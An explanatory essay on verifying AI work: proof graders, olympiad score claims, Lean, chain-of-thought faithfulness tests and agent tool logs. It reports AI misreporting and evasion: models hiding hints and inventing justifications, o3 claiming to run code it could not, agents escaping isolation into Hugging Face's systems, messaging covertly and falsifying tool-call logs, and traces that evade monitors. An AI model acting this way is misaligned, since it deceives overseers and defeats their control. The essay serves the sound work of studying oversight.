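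A smaller model showed the same problem. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude judge the reasoning in 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Claude classed the reasoning as flawed in 26.28% of the correct responses. One example from the paper's training data asks for the fewest weighings needed to find a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solution starts by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. It then draws deductions from which side is heavier, but these are worthless because the sides would differ by 5 grams even if all the coins were genuine. The solution still ends with the correct answer, two weighings.

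Ye and colleagues also explain why training on final answers doesn't remove such solutions. Let α be the chance that a model reasons validly and ε the chance that invalid reasoning happens to reach the right answer. If valid reasoning always reaches it, the model's expected score is

α + ε(1 − α).

Training can raise this score by raising α, but it also rewards every lucky success counted in the second term. ε was 0.67 in Guo and colleagues' data, although Ye and colleagues assume it is small.

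### Expert marks

Traditionally, an expert checks a proof, usually against a marking scheme, and gives a mark or a verdict. At the IMO, each of the six problems is worth up to 7 points, with partial credit. In the published results (IMO, 2026), one contestant scored 7, 0, 1, 7, 5 and 1, for a total of 21. Three complete solutions and three blank pages would also earn 21, so you can't tell from a total how many proofs were sound.

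Experts can overlook an error in a long argument or disagree about whether a gap matters. Any specialised subject also has few experts. First Proof is a test in which mathematicians set research problems from their own fields. When OpenAI published its attempts at the first ten problems, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

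On full olympiad proofs, models have gone from poor to nearly full marks in little over a year. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports that no model did well at first on the March 2025 USAMO, the American national olympiad. That July, the models that *MathArena* (2025) tested on the IMO's proof problems scored below 40%, while experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 of 42 points. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO, according to Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*, which is a blog post and therefore a weaker source.

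It is harder to tell how well models write research proofs. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Nature*) reports that the best model scored 6 out of 10 in the First Proof round of June 2026. With ten problems, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, and newer models have since appeared. Still, this is one of the few recent results on research problems that doesn't come from a developer's account of its own successes.

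### Language models as graders

Because experts are scarce, developers increasingly have language models grade proofs. The grader receives the problem, the proof, instructions and sometimes a reference solution, and returns a verdict with an explanation.

A model can judge a proof as a whole or one step at a time. Guo and colleagues built ParaStepVerifier, which splits a solution into steps and asks a model whether each one follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The solution passes only if every step does, which can make the tool too strict with long proofs. If the model wrongly rejected 5% of valid steps, independently each time, a sound solution of five steps, about the average in the data set, would fail 23% of the time, and one of 13 steps, the longest there, would fail 49% of the time.

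With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the underlying model, ParaStepVerifier raised the F1 score from 75.9% to 83.4%. F1 combines the share of rejected solutions that are flawed with the share of flawed solutions that the grader rejects. A grader that rejects too many solutions can still get a high F1 score. On the 146 problems with answers, a grader that rejected every solution would score 75%.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (April 2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, used a better measure, balanced accuracy, which averages the share of sound proofs that a grader accepts and the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. A grader that rejects everything therefore gets 50%. The study tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on three sets of olympiad-level proofs written by language models and marked by human experts. In two of the sets, only proofs that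 earned all 7 points counted as correct.

The graders' balanced accuracy, averaged over three sets of instructions, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also had each grader judge the same proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. The smaller models were up to 25% behind on this measure. A consistent grader can still be inaccurate, since it can make the same mistake every time.

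The wording of the instructions strongly affected grading accuracy. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step evaluation lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because the model rejected many sound proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a grader going line by line can miss how the proof's overall structure resolves an apparent problem in one place.

The smaller models lagged mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs, and the researchers found two typical ways this happened. Sometimes the grader repeated the faulty argument and approved it. At other times it made up the missing justification and passed the proof as if the justification had been there. One of the prompts that the researchers found with Claude Code's help uses this second tendency by asking the model to repair the proof, then mark it incorrect if the repair was more than trivial.

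No single prompt caught everything, so they combined twelve verdicts from eight different prompts and accepted a proof only if at least eight of the twelve verdicts were favourable. With this method, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set of proofs rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, and its consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

A grader can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on AI oversight counts correct verdicts without checking whether the judge found the actual flaw. A grader that objects to the wrong line may do badly on the next proof. Naik and colleagues did check this, and found that about 15% of the errors reported by two of the smaller models didn't match the known errors. Another model, GPT-5 Mini, had identified those known errors, and the researchers inspected only 15 of its 140 annotations,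 so some of the mismatches may come from mistakes in the annotations.

The chance that an accepted proof is sound also depends on how many of the submitted proofs are sound. Take a grader that accepts 88% of sound proofs and rejects 88% of flawed ones, which is about the best result in the study. If half of 1,000 proofs are sound, it accepts 440 sound proofs and 60 flawed ones, so 12% of what it accepts is flawed. If only 100 are sound, as might happen with open research problems, it accepts 88 sound proofs and 108 flawed ones, so 55% of what it accepts is flawed. A grader that is useful for olympiad proofs can therefore be nearly useless for checking claimed solutions to open problems.

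### Perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad

When companies announce olympiad results, it matters who graded them. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores, but OpenAI hadn't officially entered. The Independent quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming DeepMind's 35 points. When companies called their results officially graded, sragavan99 (2025) objected in *IMO 2025* that consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from grading through official channels.

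In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their models had scored 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, Xiaohongshu described its result as the first perfect score by a large language model under the IMO's official judging process. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline, without human help.

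Four more perfect scores circulated at the same time, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. According to Jurnalul, these came from a separate experiment by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, who used AI agents built on Claude as graders. Much of the press treated all six results as equivalent. Anthropic develops Claude, so one version of Claude was grading another's work, and there is some evidence that this inflates scores. In the USAMO grading that Intelligibberish describes, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both gave their own solutions higher scores than they deserved. Human reviewers had to change only three of the final scores in that grading, by at most two points each, so the four perfect scores may well be nearly right, but an error of even one point would make a claim of 42 out of 42 false.

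Official grading establishes whether the submitted proofs deserve their marks, but little else. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reported Dolinar's 2025 statement that the IMO could not validate the methods behind the AI entries, including the amount of computing used. A company may have generated many solutions and submitted the best one, which a human contestant can't do. That would not make the proof less sound, but it would weaken the comparison with human contestants.

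### What a formal proof settles

Formal verification checks the steps of a proof without relying on a grader's judgment. Lean, the best-known system for this in current AI work, is a programming language in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program checks each step against fixed logical rules and either accepts the proof or reports an error. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. The check itself can still go wrong in a few narrow ways, such as a bug in the core program or an unnoticed extra axiom, though Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses.

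Lean often rejects sound proofs, because it does not accept gaps, even those any mathematician could fill in seconds. Turning an ordinary proof into a formal one can take a lot of work, particularly in fields whose basic definitions nobody has yet written in Lean.

A formal check doesn't establish that the statement proved is the one its author meant. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and nobody knows whether there are infinitely many. A correct formal version of the conjecture that there are would be "for every number n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime". If someone leaves out "greater than n", the statement becomes trivial, because p = 3 works for every n. Lean will accept a one-line proof of it, with no indication that the actual conjecture is still unsolved. An unnoticed assumption can be similarly misleading. If a proof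 takes an earlier result as given, Lean establishes only that the conclusion holds *if* that result does.

A formal proof does not show that the prose published alongside it is correct, because the prose may contain a mistake that is not in the formal version.

Some tests have models write formal proof steps so that a program can grade their reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in very simple logical notation. Its checker allows minor notation errors and reports the first real error. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a contest graded only on final answers, scored 6% on one of the proof-writing tasks. The two tests also cover different subject matter, so unsound reasoning explains only part of that drop. Models often wrote inferences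 that they rejected when shown them on their own, so a model's ability to spot an error does not guarantee that its own proofs are free of it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites the repository. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

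OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 others, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected claims (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Three manuscripts out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, since nobody had checked all the others in a day.

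Selection makes the unformalised results harder to judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes something that looks like a proof for the other 3,700. An internal check that accepts 95% of sound proofs and 2% of flawed ones would pass 285 sound proofs and 74 flawed ones, so about a fifth of the published set would be wrong. If the model offers no proof for most of the problems it can't solve, that share would be much smaller. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders work out which case applies. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's release of ten results in August also came without information on how many other problems the company had tried unsuccessfully, though it did include Lean files.

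Independent review has only begun. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, has not endorsed the findings. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to have errors, possibly serious. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. The article also reports that ChatGPT labelled at least one of the prominent results a serious hallucination, but this is weak evidence because model graders often err on much easier proofs.

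Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. A reviewer of the verified manuscript can concentrate on whether the formal statement and its definitions match the problem, but somebody still has to check the arguments in the others line by line.

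## Whether written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer

Mathematicians often find a proof by trying examples and following hunches, then publish only the finished argument, which can be sound and still give little idea of how they found it. Many language models write a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought) before they answer, and this too can be sound without showing how the model reached its answer. A trace is faithful if it reports what led the model to its answer, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

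A pupil who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 and writes "I crossed out both sixes" has given a faithful account of an unsound method. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model gave an unfaithful account, though the method it described was sound. Lindsey and colleagues had traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of it worked like a lookup table, with internal features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying, and did not mention the lookup.

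A trace can also include a step the model didn't use and leave out one it did. Suppose a model is finding the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the third side is 16, then adds 13 and correctly gets 30. Adding 16 would have given 33, so the 13 must have come from a computation that the trace doesn't show.

Barez and colleagues include soundness among their four conditions for a faithful explanation, though they grant that it isn't a strict condition, since a model can itself reason badly. It is more useful to treat soundness and faithfulness separately, because someone looking for bad arguments needs a trace that shows them openly.

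A reader can sometimes spot an inconsistency, like the 16 that became 13, but usually can't tell from the text alone whether a trace is faithful, because a model could write the same words however it reached the answer. Researchers therefore change something and see what happens to the answer, or they examine the network's internal activity.

### Planting a hint

In the most common test, the tester asks the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

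Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were meant to be worrying, such as a message telling the model it had gained unauthorized access to the system, followed by the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of prompts that included the unauthorized-access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

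The traces that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The team suspected that the models did not much need their traces to answer these questions. It therefore trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct answers, to make it rely more on its trace. The rate of mentions rose at first, by 63% in relative terms on one evaluation and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad exam, and 20% on the GPQA science questions.

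A further experiment rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The model learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings, fewer than 2% of its traces included an acknowledgment of this. The traces often contained an invented argument for the wrong answer instead.

Anthropic acknowledges that hints like these are artificial and that multiple-choice quizzes differ from real work. It also points out that the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. A hint may be harder to leave out when the model has to write out its reasoning to use it.

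Chance is another complication. A model whose answers vary from run to run will sometimes land on the hinted option without any help from the hint. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, allow for this with a formula from epidemiology. If the model gives the hinted answer at a rate of p₁ with the hint and p₀ without it, then the share of hinted answers that the hint influenced is at least

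R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 15% without it. Then R is (60 − 15)/60 = 0.75, so the hint influenced at least three quarters of the hinted answers the model gave when it had the hint. If only 30% of the traces for those answers mention the hint, then it influenced at least 45% of the answers without being mentioned in their traces. We can't tell from this calculation which answers those were, so it supports a claim about the model's traces in general but not about any single trace.

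### Deciding what counts as a mention

The result of a hint test can change a great deal depending on who or what judges whether each trace acknowledges the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran hint tests on 12 openly available reasoning models and collected 10,276 cases in which a model switched to a hinted wrong answer. For a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young gave the same cases to three classifiers.

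The first classifier searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and classed 74.4% of the traces as faithful. The second passed the cases that the patterns missed to a panel of three language models, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer and classed 69.7% as faithful.

The models' ranking also changed. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the second classifier, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. Someone choosing a model for the honesty of its traces would therefore have chosen differently depending on the classifier.

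The disagreement was greatest for hints in which a person suggests the answer. The panel classifier classified 97.3% of these cases as faithful, while Claude classified 53.9% as faithful. Of the 2,034 cases, 883 were classified as faithful only by the panel classifier and two only by Claude. A trace might mention a professor's opinion and then argue for the same option on other grounds, without presenting the opinion as the reason for the answer. The mention is enough for someone who only wants to know that a hint was present, but a trace used to explain the answer has to present the hint as the reason.

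Young doesn't claim that any of the three classifiers is right. The usual correction for an imperfect classifier requires a set of reliable labels, which the study lacks. Readers also can't directly compare Anthropic's 39% for R1 with the study's 94.8% from the panel classifier and 74.8% from Claude, because the prompts and model versions differed too.

The result also depends on which text the judge reads. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but in about 28.6% of the answers that followed them. Young interprets the difference as suppression, although a final answer normally leaves out much of the working. Either way, a user who sees only the final explanation has less evidence than someone who can read the trace.

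### Changing the trace

A second kind of test alters the trace. Lanham and colleagues (2023) truncated traces from Claude models, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them, then checked whether the answers changed. According to Young's summary, how much the trace affected the answer varied substantially from task to task.

If a tester removes the second half of a model's written reasoning and the model still gives the same answer, it didn't need that half to reach the answer. If the tester changes a 144 in the reasoning to 154 and the final answer changes to match, the model was using the written number. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the reasoning, or it may have corrected the mistake. Even a clear effect shows only that the text influenced the answer. The text may still leave out something that shaped it, such as a hint.

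Researchers sometimes run such analyses only on questions that the model answered correctly. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) measured how much that restriction can change the result. They gave models tasks made of linked integer calculations, then repeated each task with one intermediate value replaced. A program calculated what the new answer should be, and a model passed if it gave that answer.

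GLM-5.3 passed on 50.7% of all 1,000 tasks, but on 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly. Looking only at correct answers therefore raised the estimate by 7.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 10.4. The model had answered 515 tasks correctly, so its pass rate on the other 485 must have been only about 43%. Let A be 1 when the model passes after the change and C be 1 when its original answer was right. The gap between the two estimates is then exactly

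gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

The covariance is positive when the tasks that a model gets right are also the ones on which it passes. For GLM-5.3, 42.8% of the gap was associated with differences in the number of operations, since tasks with fewer operations were easier in both versions. But the gap can be negative. Suppose a model works through half its tasks properly and gets 60% of them right, and uses a shortcut on the other half and gets 90% right. Properly worked answers make up 50% of the total but only 40% of the correct ones, so a study of correct answers alone would make the model look less faithful than it is.

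All four models that scored below perfect accuracy in Pan and Pan's tests had a positive gap, though only two of the gaps were statistically significant on their own. The tasks were all arithmetic. To pass, a model also had to get the changed sum right, so a model that followed its own steps but made a mistake in the last one would fail. The measure therefore reflects both faithfulness and arithmetic skill, and the 7.4-point figure can't be applied to other tests.

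Other work provides some evidence that wrong answers and unfaithful reasoning are linked. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined traces that already had faithfulness labels and found that a wrong final answer predicted an "unfaithful" label better than any of the algorithmic signals it compared. The prediction was weak, scoring 0.696 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A study that discards wrong answers may therefore discard a disproportionate number of its unfaithful traces.

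### Finding the answer before the text states it

The third test uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers, such as which option the model will eventually choose.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to find out how early the final answer could be read from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. They compared the probes with two other methods at many points in each reasoning trace. In the first, they stopped the model and made it choose an option immediately. In the second, they showed the trace so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to name the answer reached in the text or reply that there wasn't one yet.

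On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final choice with high accuracy from near the start. The reader of the text reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA Diamond, whose questions usually take several steps of reasoning, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

The researchers measured this by comparing how fast the probe and the text reader improved over the course of the trace. A difference of zero means that the two improved at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast between benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond, so even on the harder questions part of its trace added less than it seemed to.

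Boppana and colleagues call the early-answer traces performative, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were deliberating when it is already confident of its answer. Early stopping results support this reading. Ending the trace once a probe predicted the model's answer with high confidence cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

But a correct prediction doesn't prove that the model had already settled on its answer. A doctor's first impression may match her final diagnosis nine times in ten, and she may still order tests in case this is the tenth. A probe that predicted her diagnosis from that impression would be right nine times in ten, even though she hadn't yet decided. The text reader could also reply that no answer was available yet, which counted as a miss, so some of the early gap between it and the probe may come from its declining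 to guess.

Some of the written deliberation did match what was happening inside the model. Backtracking and expressions of sudden realisation appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's confidence also shifted a lot. The results were inconsistent on whether those shifts happened at the same point in the trace as the backtracking or realisation.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes a trace unfaithful

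People often treat reasoning traces as explanations. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and 217 of them relied on the trace as an account of a model's computation, either in their main method or in a safety argument. The first version of their paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 244 papers that treated traces as a way to interpret models. Both versions argue against relying on traces this way without further checks.

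Much of the evidence comes from hint tests. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to what those tests measure. They argue that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false, because a network's computation is spread over many parallel operations and any account of it in sentences must leave things out.

They tested this on three small models, with three to eight billion parameters. By the hint test, at least 80% of the traces were unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those traces. Replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in about 20–40% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B with the professor hint, and generally in fewer than 20% for the other two models. They also used a method that makes a model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half the traces they could examine contained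 a step whose unlearning changed the answer. This standard is lenient, because a trace passes if it has just one influential step.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the estimate reached almost 90% with 16 traces. They take the increase as a sign that the traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since they think real unfaithfulness would keep the estimate flat as k grew. But the estimate will rise for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If each trace independently mentioned it 13% of the time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%, yet someone who read a single trace would still find no mention 87% of the time. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or in black squares marking the answer.

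The paper's strongest evidence is against a different claim, that the trace is only a story added after the model has chosen its answer. The paper separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace, and found that traces could carry part of the hint's influence, and so help produce the answer, without mentioning the hint.

Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still a dangerous risk, though they agree that a trace need only describe the critical causes, not every internal operation. If adding a one-sentence hint to the prompt changes the answer, the hint is a critical cause by any ordinary standard, and an explanation that omits it will mislead a reader who wants to know why the model chose C. It is fair to call the trace incomplete, but that doesn't help the reader find the missing cause.

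### Clues that take work to use

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons why a trace might reveal what a model is doing. The model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't have to, or it may be unable to do the task without writing. The hint tests relied mostly on the first reason, because a model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing out any reasoning. If the hint is in a code that takes six steps of arithmetic to decode, the model may have to write those steps down.

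METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) summarises a study in which METR gave models questions they couldn't feasibly answer without such a clue and checked whether an automated monitor could detect the clue's use from the trace. When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the trace almost always contained enough information to detect that use.

METR also found evidence that automated monitors detect complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning. The result for clues doesn't apply to clues that a model can use without writing out any reasoning, such as the hints in Anthropic's test.

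Even with a very good monitor, how far anyone can trust a flag depends on how common clue use is, just as the value of a proof grader's approval depends on how many of the proofs are sound. Take an invented detector that catches 99% of the traces that use a clue (its sensitivity) and clears 96% of those that don't (its specificity). If 100 of 10,000 traces use a clue, it flags 99 of them. It also flags 4% of the other 9,900, which is 396 traces. The chance that a flagged trace really used a clue is therefore

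99 / (99 + 396) = 20%.

If half the traces used a clue, 96% of the detector's flags would be right. If only 1% did, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.9% for nine flags in ten to be right. Someone who uses it to search for rare misconduct should expect most of its flags to be wrong and have people or a second test check them. At the same 1% rate, only about one in 9,500 of the traces it doesn't flag would have used a clue.

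### What a trace can leave out even when the model needs it

Bürger and colleagues show that even when a model needs to write something down to reach its answer, it doesn't need to write down everything that affects the answer. They gave models hard tasks, including diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's symptoms, laboratory values and other details. They counted a reasoning trace as necessary only if the model would have had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without it. In those cases, the model can't simply have chosen the answer first and justified it afterwards.

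On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which the trace was necessary, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never acknowledged either influence. For example, a model may need to write out a conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, while the patient's sex affects the diagnosis in a single internal step that doesn't appear in the text.

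The researchers therefore distinguish traces that the model doesn't need from those it needs to reach the answer, and both from traces it needs to process the particular influence that a reader is looking for. In the most demanding category, the model has to devote a long run of consecutive steps mainly to that influence. They didn't test that category, but they found omissions in all the others. They suspect that a long enough run would make the influence visible. METR's harder clues probably belong in the untested category, since the model had to work through the clue itself. That would reconcile the two results, although the four models in this study came from only two families, Qwen-3 and Gemma-4.

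A written reasoning trace is strong evidence about work that the model couldn't have done without writing. If a model almost never solves a problem when it has to answer at once, but solves it after writing out 20 intermediate values that lead to the result, it very probably relied heavily on the written calculation. A tester can strengthen that conclusion by changing one of the values and checking whether the answer changes to match. The trace may still contain errors, which step-by-step grading is meant to find. It also doesn't prove that the model ran a program or opened a file that it mentions, because that requires a record of the model's actions.

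The absence of a mention in a trace is much weaker evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, so a trace with no mention is 0.75 times as likely if the model used a hint as if it didn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of a hidden influence should lower that only to 43%. With a detector as good as the hypothetical one above, an unflagged trace would lower the same 50% to about 1%. A trace that doesn't mention the influence of patient sex gives almost no information about whether that influence was there, because traces almost never acknowledge it.

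The measured rates come from particular models, and newer models may reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model's traces are harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and those tests don't show how often Astra would do so unprompted. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall, but concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the trace.

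## What tool logs show about what a system did

A language model on its own only produces text. To search a database or run a program, it writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. The scaffold passes the call to the outside software and returns the result to the model as more text. An AI agent repeats this over many steps, choosing each action based on the results so far. A tool log records these calls and results, and it can settle questions that a reasoning trace can't, such as whether the model opened a file it mentions.

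### Three records of one action

Suppose an airline's AI customer-service agent tells a passenger that it has refunded her $200 fare. That statement is the model's own report. The tool log may contain a refund call for $200, which would show that the model submitted a refund request. Evidence that the money moved would come from the airline's payment system, which records the transactions it carries out.

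If a model reports a refund but a complete log has no refund call, the model made the refund up. If the log has the call but the payment system rejected it, the model tried and then misreported the result. The model's report, the log and the payment system's record can also all match when the refund itself was a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

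*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), by the research lab Transluce, reports that the OpenAI model claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. Someone who read only the conversation could easily have believed the claim, because a model can write plausible program output without running anything. Even a correct result wouldn't have supported the claim, since the model might have worked it out or remembered it. The list of available tools was enough to show that the claim was false, but it doesn't explain why the model made it. The model might have been imitating programmers in its training data or covering up a guess, for example.

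A log can also show that an agent did something other than the task. Kirgis and colleagues describe a test in which an agent had to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the paper's scripts. The agent read the results from text files instead. An answer check would have accepted the figure, and the agent had made tool calls, but none of them ran the scripts.

### When a missing entry refutes a claim

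A missing log entry refutes a claim that a system took some action only if the log would have recorded that action. This is easy to establish for o3's claims to have run code, because it had no way to run any. It is harder for an agent with many tools. Some scaffolds log only certain tools, some logs stop when a run crashes, and an agent may hand part of its work to another agent whose log is elsewhere.

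Suppose an agent reports an action that doesn't appear in its log, and the log captures 90% of the agent's actions. The entry would be missing 10% of the time if the agent took the action and always if it didn't, so someone who thought the report had a 50% chance of being true should lower that to about 9%. If the log captured 99.9% of actions, the missing entry would lower it to about 0.1%. Both figures assume that entries go missing at random. If a crash wiped out the last hour of the log and the report is about that hour, the missing entry is not evidence either way.

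This problem came up in an unusually large investigation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they had found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

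To find out how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the action that had posted it. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had gaps, so the share of activity they could see was lower, a bit over 90%. This check was possible because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

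A log entry can also mislead. METR found that agents had falsified some recorded tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, in what looked like small tests. A record the agent can't access, such as the airline's payment ledger, is therefore better evidence than one kept on a machine the agent controls.

### How people analyse logs

People can't read most agent logs in full, because one task can take 100 million tokens or more (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*). Evaluators therefore have language models do most of the reading. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a procedure meant to keep the models from searching vaguely for anything odd.

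Log analysis starts with a stated question, because the question determines which errors matter. If the aim is to find out whether a coding agent ever deleted a database, the model reading the logs should flag every possible case. People can quickly dismiss false alarms, but they will never see a deletion the model missed. If the aim is to estimate how much some behaviour affects scores, false alarms and misses can both bias the estimate.

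The evaluator then checks that the logs contain the information needed to answer the question. To decide whether an agent broke the rules, the evaluator needs to see all its instructions, which may come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's developer.

The evaluator next writes a rubric, a procedure for deciding whether a log shows the behaviour. The evaluator starts with a broad question, reads some logs, and adds conditions as confusing cases turn up. "Did the agent cheat?" might become "Did the agent open a page containing the answer to this task, and did its submission use that answer?" A model applies the rubric to all the logs, and people check a sample of its labels, preferably from logs that nobody used in writing the rubric. Kirgis and colleagues suggest sampling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged logs. This lets people measure how often the model is wrong about each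 kind, but the overall accuracy on such a sample is not a reliable estimate of accuracy on a full set in which the behaviour is rare.

Finally, the evaluator counts how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. Suppose agents pass 80 of 200 runs (40%), and the reader correctly identifies 24 runs in which the agent looked up the answer. Lookups can account for at most 2 of the 40 percentage points if four of those 24 runs passed, and at most 10 if 20 of them passed.

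In the second case, agents passed 83% of the runs in which they looked up the answer and 34% of the others, but the lookups may not account for the whole difference. Well-known problems may be easier to solve as well as easier to find answers to online. To measure the effect of the lookups, an evaluator has to block the pages and run the same tasks again.

### The flawed tasks in τ-Bench Airline

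Kirgis and colleagues tried the procedure on τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test in which a language model plays the passenger. The agent has to talk to the passenger, look up and change bookings in a database, and follow the airline's written policy. The researchers used logs from 13 models to examine whether the benchmark made the agents look worse than they were.

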